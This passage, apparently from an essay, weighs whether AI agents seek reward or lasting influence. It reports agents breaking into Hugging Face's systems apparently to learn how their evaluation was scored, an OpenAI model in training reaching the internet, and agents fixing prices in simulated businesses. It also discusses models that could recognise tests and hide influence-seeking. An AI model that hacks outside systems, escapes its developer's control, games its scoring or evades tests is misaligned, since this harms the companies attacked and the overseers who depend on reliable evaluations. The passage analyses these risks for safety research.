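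METR also judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. If so, the attack is evidence that they were seeking a score rather than lasting influence. That is only partly reassuring, because the agents still broke into another company's systems, and a system that seeks only a score can do serious harm if people or computers are obstacles to getting it.

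The incident of 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training got onto the internet, is harder to interpret. Internet access can help a model finish its task, but it could also help it act outside its developer's control. The price-fixing in the simulated vending businesses is just as ambiguous, since the agents' task was to maximise profit.

None of this evidence shows a model seeking influence for its own sake. The clearest sign would be a model that gave up reward to stay in use. For example, researchers could convince a model that they would release the version with a middling score and retire the one with the highest. A model that wanted only reward would still aim for the top score, while one that sought influence would aim for the middling score. A model that wanted to help people might do the same if it thought it could do more good after release. To tell the two apart, the researchers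 would have to vary what the released version would be doing.

A shortage of such evidence doesn't prove much, because models that seek influence would try not to produce any. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model seeks influence, and has a test that detects a model that does one time in five and never flags one that doesn't. If the model passes, the chance falls only to 8.2 per cent. Repeating the test would help little if the model had learned to recognise it.
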